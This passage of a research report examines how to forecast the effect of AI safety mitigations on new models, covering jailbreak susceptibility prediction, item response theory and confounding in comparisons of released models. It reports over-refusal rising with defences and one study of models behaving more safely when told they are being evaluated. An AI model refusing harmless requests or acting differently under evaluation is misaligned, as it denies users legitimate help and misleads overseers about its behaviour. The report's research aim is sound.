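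The infant data are an especially easy test of confounding because the raw difference is only about 0.02 standard deviations from the true average effect, according to Melnychuk and colleagues. Iwata and Chikahara's largest improvement and one of Aloui and colleagues' four savings come from these data.

None of these papers applies its method to safety mitigations. An output filter would make a good test case, because an evaluator can observe the outcome of every prompt both with and without the filter. With results from a few dozen models, the evaluator could hide most of the data from one model at a time and check whether a cross-task method predicts the filter's effect better than partial pooling does. To test how the method handles confounding, the evaluator could hide results in a pattern that imitates developers' choices, for example by keeping mostly filtered results for the safer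 models and unfiltered results for the others.

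## How well have such predictions done on models held out of the data?

Researchers can test a prediction method by hiding some models' results and predicting them from the rest. In jailbreak tests, methods have predicted a hidden model's harm rate fairly well when they could use a few of that model's responses. There is much less evidence on how well they predict the change in harm rate from a mitigation. Most tests chose the hidden models at random, so these models had more in common with the rest than a new frontier model would.

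### Placing models by their responses

*Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026) came closest to testing what a developer needs. It used 82 chat models from 24 providers, from the small Llama 3.2 1B to large systems such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers sent every model the same prompts, called probes, and compared the responses instead of recording traits such as size or release date. Of the 2,622 probes, 254 were harmless and the rest were jailbreak attempts.

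An embedding model turns each response into a list of numbers, and responses with similar content get similar lists. The distance between models i and k is

D = √( (1/m) × Σⱼ ‖rᵢⱼ − rₖⱼ‖² ),

where m is the number of probes and rᵢⱼ is the list for model i's response to probe j. If two models respond identically to one probe and their responses to another are 0.6 apart, the distance is √(0.36 / 2), or 0.42. A technique called multidimensional scaling then gives each model a few coordinates, eight by default, that preserve these distances as closely as possible. A regression can use the eight coordinates as traits and predict a new model's harm rate from the rates of its neighbours.

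Harmless probes worked about as well for this as a typical category of harmful ones, so the coordinates seem to capture how a model responds in general rather than its weakness to particular attacks.

### Predicting a harm rate from a few probes

The researchers randomly split the 79 models with complete results into 50 training models and 29 held-out models, and repeated this 200 times. They predicted each held-out model's harm rate on the full set from its responses to a few probes. Their main judge was a keyword rule, which marks a response as harmful unless it contains one of 30 refusal phrases or has fewer than ten characters.

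The harm rate among those few responses is a direct estimate. Helm and colleagues averaged it with the prediction from the neighbours, using weights that worked well on the training models. The direct estimate got 17% of the weight with one probe and 84% with 50. If 15 of 50 probes succeed, the direct estimate is 30%, and if the prediction from the neighbours is 40%, the combined prediction is 0.84 × 30% + 0.16 × 40%, or 31.6%. Partial pooling works in much the same way, but its weights come from estimated variances.

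The table shows how much the neighbours helped. For scale, the middle column gives the average error that direct sampling would have on a model with a true harm rate of 50%, calculated from the binomial distribution. The last column gives the improvement the researchers measured across all held-out models. Both columns are in percentage points.

| Probes | Direct sampling, average error at a true rate of 50% | Measured improvement from adding the neighbours |
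|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18.8 | 5.2 |
| 10 | 12.3 | 2.4 |
| 50 | 5.6 | 0.3 |

With five probes, the combined prediction was more accurate than either the average harm rate of all the training models or the average for those from the same provider, neither of which requires probes. Adding the Rasch model, a simple exam-scoring model, as a third component gave an average error of 10.8 points with five probes, compared with 12.5 for the Rasch model alone.

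Fifty automated probes cost very little, and with that many, using the neighbours improves the estimate by only a third of a point. The method would be more valuable where each test is expensive, as with human red-teamers, but Helm and colleagues tested only single-message automated attacks. The method is also good at finding the most vulnerable quarter of models. On a measure where guessing would score about 0.25 and a perfect ranking would score 1, the combined prediction scored 0.84 with ten probes and 0.94 with 50.

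The choice of judge mattered more than any of these improvements. The average harm rate was 51% under the keyword rule and 23% when GPT-4o-mini judged a sample of the same responses. The two judges ranked the models similarly (rank correlation 0.87), but their rates for a given model differed by 29 percentage points on average. A developer who needs the rate itself, not just a ranking, has to choose a judge before the prediction method makes much difference.

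Random splits also make the task easier than a real forecast. For example, the collection includes three versions of GPT-4o, so when one was held out, the training models often included a very similar one. The coordinates beat the same-provider average, so they add information beyond who made a model, but this result doesn't show how well they would work for a model unlike any in the data.

A model's harm rate also depends on its system prompt. Helm and colleagues gave Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model, 100 system prompts, and its harm rate ranged from 22% to 80%. A forecast therefore applies to a model together with its system prompt, and a developer who changes the prompt may need a new forecast.

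### Choosing a defence from the nearest tested model

In a separate experiment, Helm and colleagues tested whether a defence chosen for one model also works well on its neighbours. The defence was a single example of a harmful request followed by a refusal, placed before the user's prompt. They took 220 such examples from models that rarely complied with attacks, tried them all on 23 development models, and kept the example that gave each model the lowest harm rate on 99 attacks. They then tested the chosen examples on other models, the targets, with 550 attacks.

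Thirty targets had a development model from the same provider. On these, the example chosen for the nearest development model lowered the harm rate by 32.7 points on average, while an example chosen for a model from the same provider lowered it by 28.6 points (p = 0.004). With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the reductions were 22.1 and 21.2 points (p = 0.04). Under the keyword rule, the nearest model's example did better on 14 targets and worse on 8, with 8 ties.

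The advantage also depends on how the analyst measures distance. Under the keyword rule, it ranged from 2.0 to 4.1 points across seven versions of the space, which used different numbers of coordinates or none, and it wasn't statistically significant with 8 or 16 coordinates. The researchers reported the largest advantage, 4.1 points, although they chose that version by cross-validation.

A developer may not need many development models. On the 15 targets that received every development model's example, using three well-spread development models achieved 93% of the reduction achieved with all 23, as measured by the keyword rule, and 99% as measured by the model judge. One reason may be that a few examples work well on almost all targets. The same example was the best choice for about 40% of targets, and Helm and colleagues conclude that the quality of the examples limits the results more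 than the choice of development model.

Under the keyword rule, examples chosen for a development model without regard to distance, whether a random model or one from the same provider, did no better on the 30 targets than examples picked at random. Chance may partly explain this. A harm rate measured on 99 attacks has a standard error of up to 5 points, so the example with the lowest of 220 measured rates probably owes its rank partly to luck.

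This experiment provides much better causal evidence than a comparison of released models. The researchers decided which model got which example and measured each target with and without it, so developers' choices couldn't bias the comparison. But each model kept its own refusal training and its provider's filters, so the results measure the effect of adding a worked example to those safeguards, not the effect of the safeguards themselves. Helm and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to other kinds of defence, which they didn't test.

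The defence greatly increased over-refusal. According to the keyword rule, the development models complied with 73% of harmless prompts without a defence and 41% with their own chosen example. In a check on 11 models with attacks not used to choose the example, harm fell about as much as over-refusal rose. The fall in harm was 2 points larger than the rise in over-refusal under one judge and 2 points smaller under the other. Choosing the example with the lowest harm rate may therefore mean choosing the one that makes the model refuse almost anything.

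### Why a change is harder to predict than a rate

The errors of about 11 points in the first experiment are in the predicted harm rate. The second experiment measured how well a chosen defence worked, but not how accurately anyone could have predicted the size of its effect. A developer might pick the right defence this way and still not know whether to expect a reduction of 5 points or 40.

Predicting a mitigation's effect requires predicting two harm rates, one without the mitigation and one with it. Suppose each prediction has a standard error of 10 percentage points and the true rates are 50% and 35%. If the errors are independent, the predicted effect has a standard error of √(10² + 10²), or about 14 points, which is almost as large as the 15-point effect. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, much of the error cancels and the standard error falls to 6.3 points. That would be a useful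 forecast, but nobody knows the correlation for a new model in advance.

Probes also help less in predicting how much a mitigation will change a model's harm rate than in predicting the rate itself. Five responses from the target model are direct evidence of how it behaves now, but only indirect evidence of how it would behave after refusal training. Harm rates vary so much between models that even rough information about a model improves on guessing the average. The effect of a mitigation may vary less, or may vary for reasons that don't show in the model's ordinary responses.

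The data from the defence experiment could provide a direct test. An analyst could predict an example's effect on each target from its effects on nearby models, then check whether this is more accurate than predicting the example's average effect for every target.

### What item response theory adds

The Rasch model belongs to item response theory, a set of methods that psychologists developed for scoring exams. When analysts apply it to safety, each prompt is an exam question, or item, and a safe response counts as a correct answer. A common version gives the probability that a model responds safely as

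P(safe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))),

where θ describes the model and is higher for safer ones, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates safer models from less safe ones. The Rasch model uses the same a for every item.

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted this model to results from 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. Three underlying factors explained 77% of the variance between the 134 models with complete scores, while a single factor explained only 47%. The researchers call the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

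Scores on three benchmarks of harmful requests load on refusal strictness with one sign, and scores on a benchmark of harmless requests that look harmful load with the opposite sign. Scores on two of the three, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, correlate with scores on the harmless benchmark at between −0.67 and −0.77, so models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. The worked refusal examples changed models in the same way.

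The fitted model can also help choose which items to ask. An item is most informative if the model being tested has about an even chance of responding safely to it, so an adaptive test picks each new item based on the responses so far. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this on a held-out random quarter of the models. On three benchmarks, ten adaptively chosen items estimated the full score with 18% to 34% less error than ten random items. With 50 items, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. As with the neighbours, the advantage largely disappears once an evaluator can run a moderate number of prompts.

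In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) tested whether adaptive testing could reproduce model rankings, holding out ten models at a time on six safety benchmarks. On some benchmarks, it reproduced the full ranking with a correlation above 0.90, and on each of those it needed at least 80% fewer responses. But a developer can't tell from a ranking how much harm a mitigation would prevent.

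Item response theory is attractive for predicting effects because a mitigation might raise every model's θ by the same amount. For example, on an item with a = 1 and b = 0, a mitigation that adds 1 to θ would cut the chance of a harmful response from 50% to 27% for a model at θ = 0, and from 4.7% to 1.8% for a model at θ = 3. The same change in θ would predict both the drop of 23 percentage points and the drop of about 3.

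An experiment by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues gives a reason to doubt such predictions. They wanted to detect models that act more safely than usual during an evaluation, so they used system prompts that, much like safety prompts, asked for maximum caution, and that also announced an evaluation. When such a prompt applied to every item, it raised θ by a median of 1.69 but by 3.94 in the most extreme case, so predicting the same increase for every case would have worked poorly.

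When the extra caution covered only one category of harm or depended on a trigger phrase, θ barely changed, but the pattern of responses no longer fitted the statistical model. A statistical check flagged at least 80% of these cases, with a false alarm rate of 10%. A real mitigation aimed at one kind of harm would probably cause a similar misfit, because it would make some items much easier for the mitigated model than their fitted difficulty implies. A ten-item test calibrated on unmitigated models could then give the wrong harm rate for the mitigated model.

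Another drawback of comparing responses probe by probe is that evaluators often use different prompts. Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*, extended the coordinate method to also compare responses to similar prompts. They tested it on general benchmarks, such as mathematics, law and translation. With eight responses per task from each of 93 models, a combination that included the new method had an average error of 0.073, compared with 0.092 for direct sampling.

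The method can also predict a model's score on a task for which it has given no responses. On a second collection of 45 models, the combined method's average error for such missing scores was 0.069, compared with 0.096 for a standard method that uses only the table of scores. An evaluator could treat "harm rate with the filter" as one more task and predict the target model's missing score, though the paper doesn't try this. The researchers also designed which scores would be missing, whereas developers' choices leave gaps that may depend on the harm rate itself.

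### Predicting for models stronger than those in the data

A developer's target model is often more capable than every model in the data. In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) tested 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, using each to predict a model's full score from a subset of the questions. One simple method, which takes a random sample of questions and fits a regression to predict the rest, beat most of the others. But when the new models were stronger than the training models, accuracy dropped markedly, and few methods beat simply averaging the model's scores on the sampled questions.

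Zhang and colleagues then built a method based on augmented inverse propensity weighting, the idea behind the DR-learner's correction. To apply it to a harm rate, suppose a regression trained on older models predicts a rate of 40% over 2,000 prompts. On a random sample of 50 of those prompts, it predicts 38%, but the new model's actual rate is 20%. The regression is 18 points too high on the sample, so the corrected estimate is 40 − 18 = 22%. The correction removes the regression's systematic error on average, and the estimate is more precise than the sample's plain average of 20% if the regression predicts well which prompts are harder. The method consistently beat the plain average, even for stronger models, but they describe the gains as modest and still dependent on similarity between models.

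Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, later lowered the error of the regressions by also using combinations of questions and by selecting questions better. Their selection method did well with results from 30 or 50 earlier models but poorly with very few. Analysts will often have very few when they need earlier models tested with a particular mitigation.

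An older paper, *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (2023), also found it hard to predict how larger models would score. It used other results to predict scores for the largest versions of GPT-3 and PaLM in its data. Predicting the effect of one more worked example in the prompt was much easier. Accuracy improved consistently when the training data included a tenth of the test results, which again favours running a small test on the target model.

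Some methods can't extrapolate. If a method averages the harm rates of the five nearest models, and the five safest models in the data average 8%, it can never predict less than 8%, even for a model whose true rate is 1%. The mathematical guarantees don't cover this case either, because both papers on the coordinate method assume that the new model comes from the same population as the earlier ones.

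In Helm, Liu and Yang's collection, 67 of the 82 models form one large cluster. Three models with distinctively low harm rates (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GLM-5 and Inflection 3 Productivity) form a small cluster, although each comes from a different provider. A well-defended new model might resemble only a few models like these, or none. Easy benchmarks also make prediction harder. On one that Spagliardi and colleagues used, 67 of 77 models responded safely more than 95% of the time, so its raw scores hardly distinguish the safest models from one another.

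One encouraging result on predicting how a technique will affect stronger models concerns capability rather than safety. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) studied two techniques that improve answers: chain-of-thought prompting, which has a model reason step by step, and self-consistency, which takes the most common of several answers. The researchers used models from several families and fitted one curve to results without a technique and another to results with it. Curves fitted to weaker models predicted stronger models' results fairly accurately, both with and without the techniques.

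This is a T-learner with capability as the recorded trait, and the gap between the two curves is the estimated effect. The same approach could work for a safety mitigation if its effect changes smoothly with capability. A smooth change is less likely for harm than for mathematics problems. Mathematics scores tend to rise with capability, but how readily a model refuses depends heavily on how its developer trained it, which can change abruptly between releases.

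### What must stay the same for an effect to carry over

An effect measured on earlier models carries over if new models with the same recorded traits respond to the mitigation in the same way on average. The average effect can then be recalculated for a different mix of models. In the invented example, the filter lowers the harm rate by 10 points on type A models and 20 on type B, so the average change is −15 points when half the models are of each type. If nine tenths of the next generation are type B and each type's effect stays the same, the average becomes 0.1 × (−10) + 0.9 × (−20) = −19 points. The data provide no estimate for a new type C.

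If a filter halves the harm rate on earlier models, predicting that it will do the same on a new one assumes that this ratio, and whatever produces it, stays constant, though the harm rates themselves can change. A filter that catches half of the harmful responses in plain English might catch far fewer from a stronger model that can follow an attacker's instruction to answer in code. If no earlier model could do that, no trait in the data would predict the filter's failure.

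The mitigation, the attacks and the judge must also stay comparable. The model's other safeguards matter too, because a filter adds little if new refusal training already prevents the responses the filter would have blocked.

A developer can partly check whether a forecast is reliable by sending the target model a few dozen probes and measuring its distance from the models already tested. In Helm, Liu and Yang's experiment, transferred examples worked less well the further the target was from the development model, with a rank correlation of −0.88 across ten groups of distances. A large distance is therefore a good reason to distrust the forecast, but a small distance is weaker evidence in its favour, because two models can respond alike without a mitigation and still respond differently once it is applied.

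## Why does developers' choice of mitigation mislead the estimate?

A forecast for a new model relies on effects measured on earlier ones. If an analyst measured those effects by comparing released models with and without the mitigation, the results also depend on why developers applied it to some models and not others.

### How developers decide which models get which safeguards

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in December 2025, covers two years of research on more than 30 leading systems. The institute found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested, but its experts needed 10 minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. The institute attributes such differences mainly to how much effort a company puts into its defences and which systems it chooses to protect with the most advanced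 ones.

In data from a public attack competition, models' scores on GPQA, a benchmark of general capability, explained only about 10% of the variation in their robustness to attack (R² = 0.097). In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies (2025) says that more capable models tend to be more robust, but that the trend is much too small to explain the jump from 10 minutes to seven hours.

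This weak correlation doesn't rule out capability as a confounder. More capable models may get better safeguards but also be harder to protect. For instance, an attacker can write to them in an encoding that a weaker monitoring model can't read. These two influences would partly cancel in the overall correlation, but an analyst who ignored capability could still misjudge a particular safeguard's effect.

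Companies also have rules that tie safeguards to dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required a stricter set of safeguards, called ASL-3, before the company could deploy a model past certain capability thresholds. Anthropic (2026) has since rewritten the policy, but version 3.3, in effect since May 2026, still has capability thresholds.

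OpenAI's Astra shows how such a rule works. On 7 August 2026, while the model was still in development, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capabilities in it. OpenAI paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, and OpenAI released the model two days later with considerably stronger protections against harmful cyber actions.

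Anthropic followed similar reasoning when it launched Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that people could misuse the model's cyber abilities to cause serious damage, so an older model answers queries on some topics instead.

Developers also add safeguards after something goes wrong. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Fable 5 returned in July with a new classifier that blocks over 99% of attempts to use the jailbreak technique that had prompted US export controls. Because Anthropic aimed the classifier at an attack already known to work, the figure probably overstates how much the classifier helps against other attacks.

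### Confounding by indication

If developers add a filter mainly to models that did badly in testing, comparing harm rates between models with and without the filter makes it look less effective than it is, because the filtered models would have had higher harm rates anyway. Epidemiologists call this problem confounding by indication, because the indication, the medical reason for prescribing a drug, also affects how patients fare. Doctors tend to give the strongest drugs to the sickest patients, so patients on those drugs may die more often than other patients even if the drugs help.

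The bias can also go the other way. A company that invests heavily in safety may put a filter around a model that its refusal training has already made fairly safe. The filtered models then have low harm rates partly because of their refusal training, which makes the filter look more effective than it is. Developers plausibly do both. An analyst who doesn't know their reasons can't tell whether a raw comparison overstates or understates the filter's effect.

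### The size of the bias in the invented example

In the invented example, the filter lowers the harm rate from 20% to 10% on the ten type A models and from 40% to 20% on the ten type B models, so its average effect is −15 percentage points. Suppose nobody recorded the models' types.

The raw difference is the average harm rate of the filtered models minus the average harm rate of the unfiltered ones. To see what it contains, add and subtract the rate that the filtered models would have had without the filter:

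raw difference = effect on filtered models + baseline difference.

The baseline difference is how much more harmful the filtered models would have been than the unfiltered ones if no model had a filter. If p is the share of models with the filter, the average effect on all models is p times the effect on the filtered models plus (1 − p) times the effect on the unfiltered ones. Substituting this gives

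raw difference = average effect + baseline difference + (1 − p) × (effect on filtered models − effect on unfiltered models).

Half the models have the filter, so p is 0.5. The table applies the formula to two ways of assigning the ten filters.

| | Filters on 8 A and 2 B models | Filters on 2 A and 8 B models |
|---|---|---|
| Average harm rate, filtered models | 12% | 18% |
| Average harm rate, unfiltered models | 36% | 24% |
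| **Raw difference** | **−24** | **−6** |
| Average effect | −15 | −15 |
| Baseline difference | 24 − 36 = −12 | 36 − 24 = +12 |
| Difference in effects, times 0.5 | 0.5 × (−12 + 18) = +3 | 0.5 × (−18 + 12) = −3 |

The filter has the same effect in both columns, but the raw comparison overstates its average effect by 9 points when developers filter mostly the safer type and understates it by 9 points when they filter mostly the more harmful type. If they filtered every B model and no A model, the filtered and unfiltered models would both have a harm rate of 20%, and the filter would appear to have no effect. If they filtered mostly the more harmful type with a weaker filter that removed only a quarter of the harm, the filter would appear to increase harm, with rates of 27% for the filtered models and 24% for the others.

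These errors carry over into the forecast. If a developer's new model is type B and has a harm rate of 40% before filtering, the developer would use the raw difference in the second column to predict a rate of 34% after filtering, but the true rate would be 20%.

With 2,000 models in the same proportions, the estimate in the first column would still average −24 points, but its standard error would be one tenth as large. Comparing models within each type would remove the bias. If the type was not recorded, the analyst can only use bounds and sensitivity analysis to examine how large the baseline difference might be.

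### Release dates and undisclosed recipes

König and colleagues regard confounding and selection as a key threat to studies that compare existing models. Observational data alone can't show that a comparison is free of confounding, so an analyst has to rely on experiments or on prior knowledge of how the data arose. König and colleagues found that researchers had made surprisingly little use of methods that adjust for confounders. They suspect that missing records are part of the reason.

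Release date is at least easy to record. König and colleagues give an example in which calendar time is a confounder. In it, newer models need less computation to reach a given benchmark score, perhaps partly because developers increasingly choose training data that resemble the benchmark tasks.

The same thing could happen with safety tests if developers train newer models on published jailbreaks. Suppose this lowers harm rates by 5 points a year, and filtered models are on average two years newer than unfiltered ones. A raw comparison would then overstate the filter's effect by 10 points. Adjusting for release date removes this bias as long as the data include old and new models both with and without the filter.

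Training recipes are a harder problem. The mix of training data alone can have thousands of components, and there are few fully documented training runs. Researchers therefore leave out most of the recipe and assume a simple formula for the rest. Pooling model families gives them a larger sample but averages over effects that may differ between families. Estimating a separate effect for each family takes more models per family than usually exist.

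Evaluators can work around missing records by giving every model in the sample the same extra training. König and colleagues describe how Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did this with data relevant to the benchmark task, to find out how much such training contributes to newer models' apparent efficiency. However, this method tests how well a finished model adapts rather than what its original training did. If an evaluator fine-tuned twenty released models on the same refusal examples, the results would show what extra refusal training does to a finished model, which may differ from what the developer's own refusal training did.

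### Bundled mitigations and shared names

Developers often add safeguards in bundles, as OpenAI did with Astra. Anthropic's plans for ASL-3, published in October 2024, combined four layers: access controls, classifiers that act during a conversation, slower and more detailed monitoring, and a rapid response to newly discovered jailbreaks.

If developers always use two mitigations together, adjustment cannot separate their effects, because the data contain no model with only one. Suppose refusal training halves a harm rate of 40%, and a filter halves the remaining 20%. Models with both have a harm rate 30 points lower than models with neither. The filter would lower the rate by 20 points in a model without refusal training and by 10 points in a model with it. An analyst who recorded only the filter would attribute all 30 points to it, overestimating its effect in both cases.

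Safeguards with the same name can differ from one model to the next. Anthropic changed Fable's safeguards at least twice in the summer of 2026, first by adding a new classifier to Fable 5 in July. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released in September, describes safeguards that produce fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch and let users look for vulnerabilities in source code. A dataset that records "cyber safeguards: yes" for all three versions of the safeguards treats them as one mitigation, so its estimate averages over versions that the next model may not use.

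Safeguards with the same name can also cover different requests. Davies describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for a narrow set of biological requests and about 10 minutes for other harmful ones, because the company had concentrated its defences on biology. Recording that model as having strong safeguards would mislead an evaluator who tests it with requests about fraud.

### Thresholds that remove the comparison group

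Overlap fails when a rule assigns a safeguard to every model above a certain capability level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes a new monitoring system that the company requires for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Within OpenAI, the propensity (the probability of receiving the safeguard) is therefore 1 at or above that level, and analysts have no unmonitored runs of equally capable models for comparison.

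Capability may affect how often a model attempts something harmful, so a fair comparison needs monitored and unmonitored models of similar capability, and the rule ensures that there are none. Suppose the weaker, unmonitored models and the stronger, monitored models both cause harm in 10% of runs. Monitoring may have had no effect, or it may have halved a harm rate that would have been 20% without it. A regression will still produce an estimate, but only by extrapolating from the weaker models.

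Comparing cases just above and just below a cut-off can sometimes help, because they may be nearly alike. König and colleagues describe a study of how a language model's vocabulary affects it, which compared word fragments that barely made it into the vocabulary with others that barely missed. This method is harder to apply to mitigations because developers release few models near any capability threshold, whereas a vocabulary has many fragments near its cut-off. The thresholds also involve judgement. For example, OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra when it merely couldn't rule out the Critical level.

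Anthropic's releases offer a better comparison for safeguards outside the model. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model in two forms. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations working in those fields can apply for Mythos. An evaluator with access to both could send them the same prompts and measure the effect of the extra safeguards. Comparing how often real users cause harm with each would again be confounded, because Anthropic vets the organisations that use Mythos.

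### Results and models that never become public

Developers also decide which results to publish. Suppose many filters each lower the harm rate by 5 points, every test has a standard error of 5 points, and developers publish only statistically significant reductions. They would publish about one test in six, and the published reductions would average about 12.5 points, two and a half times the true effect. It is hard to know how often this happens, because unpublished tests usually leave no public trace.

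Release decisions can skew the data in a similar way. Suppose developers in the invented example filter mostly type A models and release only models with harm rates of 25% or less. The eight unfiltered B models, at 40%, are never released. The only unfiltered models left are two of type A at 20%, so the raw difference shrinks from −24 to −8 points although the filter hasn't changed. OpenAI's rule against deploying High-capability models before it has dealt with their risks could have this effect, because the rule keeps the worst unprotected systems out of any dataset of released models.

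### Adjusting for traits measured too late

Adjusting for as many traits as possible to reduce confounding can make the estimate worse if the mitigation has already changed some of those traits.

Refusal training can look less effective than it is when analysts compare only models that refuse equally many harmless requests. They might do this because a model can look safe just by refusing everything, but the training itself often increases over-refusal. Suppose a trained model and an untrained one both refuse 10% of harmless requests, and training accounts for 8 of the trained model's 10 percentage points. Without training, that model would have refused only 2%, so the analyst would be comparing a naturally permissive model after training with a naturally cautious one that had none. If training reduced harm only by making a model readier to refuse, this comparison would show no effect.

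Traits fixed before the mitigation don't have this problem. For refusal training, these traits include the model's size and its capability scores from before that training. Outside evaluators often can't get those scores, because developers of proprietary models usually release only the finished version.

### An audit that credits post-training

It is easy to draw a causal conclusion from a comparison between model families. For example, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open-weight chat models on four safety benchmarks in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*. They found that over-refusal and compliance with harmful requests varied less within families than between them, and took this as a sign that post-training, the stage that includes refusal training, shapes safety behaviour more than architecture or size does.

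However, they didn't vary any model's post-training. Models from one family usually come from the same developer and have similar architectures and pre-training data, so we would expect stability within a family whichever of these mattered most.

The evidence for stability is also weak. The statistical test covers three generations of Llama and three of Qwen on ToxiGen, a benchmark of hate speech. It found no significant difference between the two families in over-refusal (p = 0.07) or harmful compliance (p = 0.14). Over-refusal also varied considerably among the three Llama models, which refused 6.6%, 17.1% and 8.6% of harmless prompts. On OR-Bench, which contains harmless prompts that look harmful, over-refusal ranged from 11.1% for Llama-3-8B to 0.26% for Llama-3.3-70B. The largest Qwen model refused 0.32%, so on this measure the largest Llama was closer to Qwen than to the smaller Llama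 models.

The results for harmful compliance depend heavily on the judge. The rates from two judge models correlated at only 0.36, compared with 0.99 for over-refusal. One judge found harmful compliance in 0.11% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to toxic prompts, and the other found it in 1.12%.

A narrower comparison within the audit's results supports its conclusion better. DeepSeek made its 32-billion-parameter R1 model by training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B further. On OR-Bench's toxic prompts, DeepSeek's version complied harmfully 15.7% of the time, while Alibaba's own chat version never did. The two share an architecture and pre-training, so their later training probably caused the difference. But that training differed in many ways, including DeepSeek's focus on reasoning, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference was due to safety training, and it does little to help a developer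 predict the effect of one refusal-training method.

### What happened when the confounder was on record

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured how much a raw comparison can change after adjustment. Kireyev used public chat logs covering 15 language models to test whether users are less likely to continue a conversation after a refusal. Each conversation is a case, the treatment is a refusal in the model's first reply, and the outcome is whether the user sends another message. The study concerns a drawback of refusals rather than the harm they prevent, but the statistical problem is the same.

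Models refuse risky prompts more often, and people who send risky prompts are more likely to leave whatever reply they get. Kireyev adjusted for the first prompt's content, using an embedding of 1,024 numbers, and for its risk score. Both describe the prompt before the model replies, so the refusal can't have changed them. Kireyev used the same kind of correction as the DR-learner, with cross-fitting.

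The table shows four of the results as percentage-point changes in the share of users who continued. Two rows use logs in which Kireyev deliberately included more risky prompts.

| Model | Raw difference | After adjustment | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koala-13b | −21 | −3.1 | −6.4 to +0.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini, risky prompts | +2 | −4.9 | −11.5 to +1.8 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, risky prompts | +13 | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 |
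| Llama-2-13b-chat | −16 | −24.5 | about 23 points wide |

For Koala-13b, adjustment removed about six sevenths of the drop that refusals seemed to cause in the share of users who continued. For GPT-4o-mini, it reversed the sign of the estimate, though the adjusted estimate is not clearly different from zero. Adjustment made much less difference for three older versions of GPT-4, where refusals still lowered the share of users who continued by 10 to 17 percentage points. The bias varied in size and direction between models in a single study, so no fixed correction would have worked for all the raw differences.

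Overlap was poor for Llama-2-13b-chat. It refused 68% of risky prompts, and for nearly half of them its estimated chance of refusing was above 90%. Few similar prompts had received an answer, so the estimate relied on extrapolation. When Kireyev kept only prompts with an estimated chance of refusal between 10% and 90%, the estimate fell from −24.5 to −18.0. Kireyev left this model out of the main results and notes that the models whose refusals an operator most wants to study may have the least informative logs.

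GPT-3.5-turbo's positive estimate probably reflects how persistent users are, which the records don't capture. Most messages after its refusals repeated or escalated the refused request. When Kireyev only compared refused and answered prompts from different users, the estimate fell to +1.9 points.

Different kinds of refusal can also have different effects. On one version of GPT-4 Turbo, short refusals lowered the share of users who continued by 16.6 percentage points, and long ones lowered it by 9.6.

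The adjustment is more credible here than it would be for released models, because language models choose their words partly at random and can refuse a prompt one time and answer it the next. One prompt appeared word for word in ten conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which refused nine times and complied once. Developers don't choose safeguards at random, and an analyst comparing released models has only a few dozen models to work with, instead of thousands of conversations with near-identical prompts.

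### Why more past tasks don't remove the bias

Cross-task learning has the same problem when its past tasks come from observational data. For task j, the method learns from an estimate

τ̂ⱼ = τⱼ + bⱼ + noise,

where τⱼ is the true effect and bⱼ is the bias from developers' choices. Averaging over J tasks reduces the noise, and the estimate settles on the average effect plus the average bias. If developers follow the same hidden rule every time, each bⱼ has the same sign and the biases don't cancel.

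Suppose every past task resembles the version of the invented example with filters mostly on type A. The true average effect is −15 points, but the raw estimates centre on −24, with a standard deviation of 10 points across tasks. With four tasks, the standard error of the average is 5 points, and a 95% interval runs from about −34 to −14, which just includes the true effect. With 100 tasks, the standard error falls to 1 point, and the interval narrows around the wrong value, running from −26 to −22 and excluding the true effect.

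Testing the method on held-out tasks wouldn't expose the error if the held-out effects were also estimated from released models. The method would predict about −24, and the biased estimate for the held-out task would also be about −24, so the forecast would look accurate. Adding traits or using a more flexible network could make it look even more accurate, because the method would get better at predicting the bias along with the effect.

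If the hidden rule differs between tasks, the average estimate may be right by luck. With half the tasks following each rule in the table, the estimates would centre on −24 and −6, which average to the correct −15. But the analyst would find a standard deviation of 9 points between tasks even if the filter worked identically in all of them, and would give the next developer a needlessly wide prediction interval. A change of policy at a few companies could also move the average away from −15.

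A method can learn about the bias from past tasks only if researchers also measured the effect in some of those tasks by switching the mitigation on and off.

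## What can be concluded when the reasons for that choice are unrecorded?

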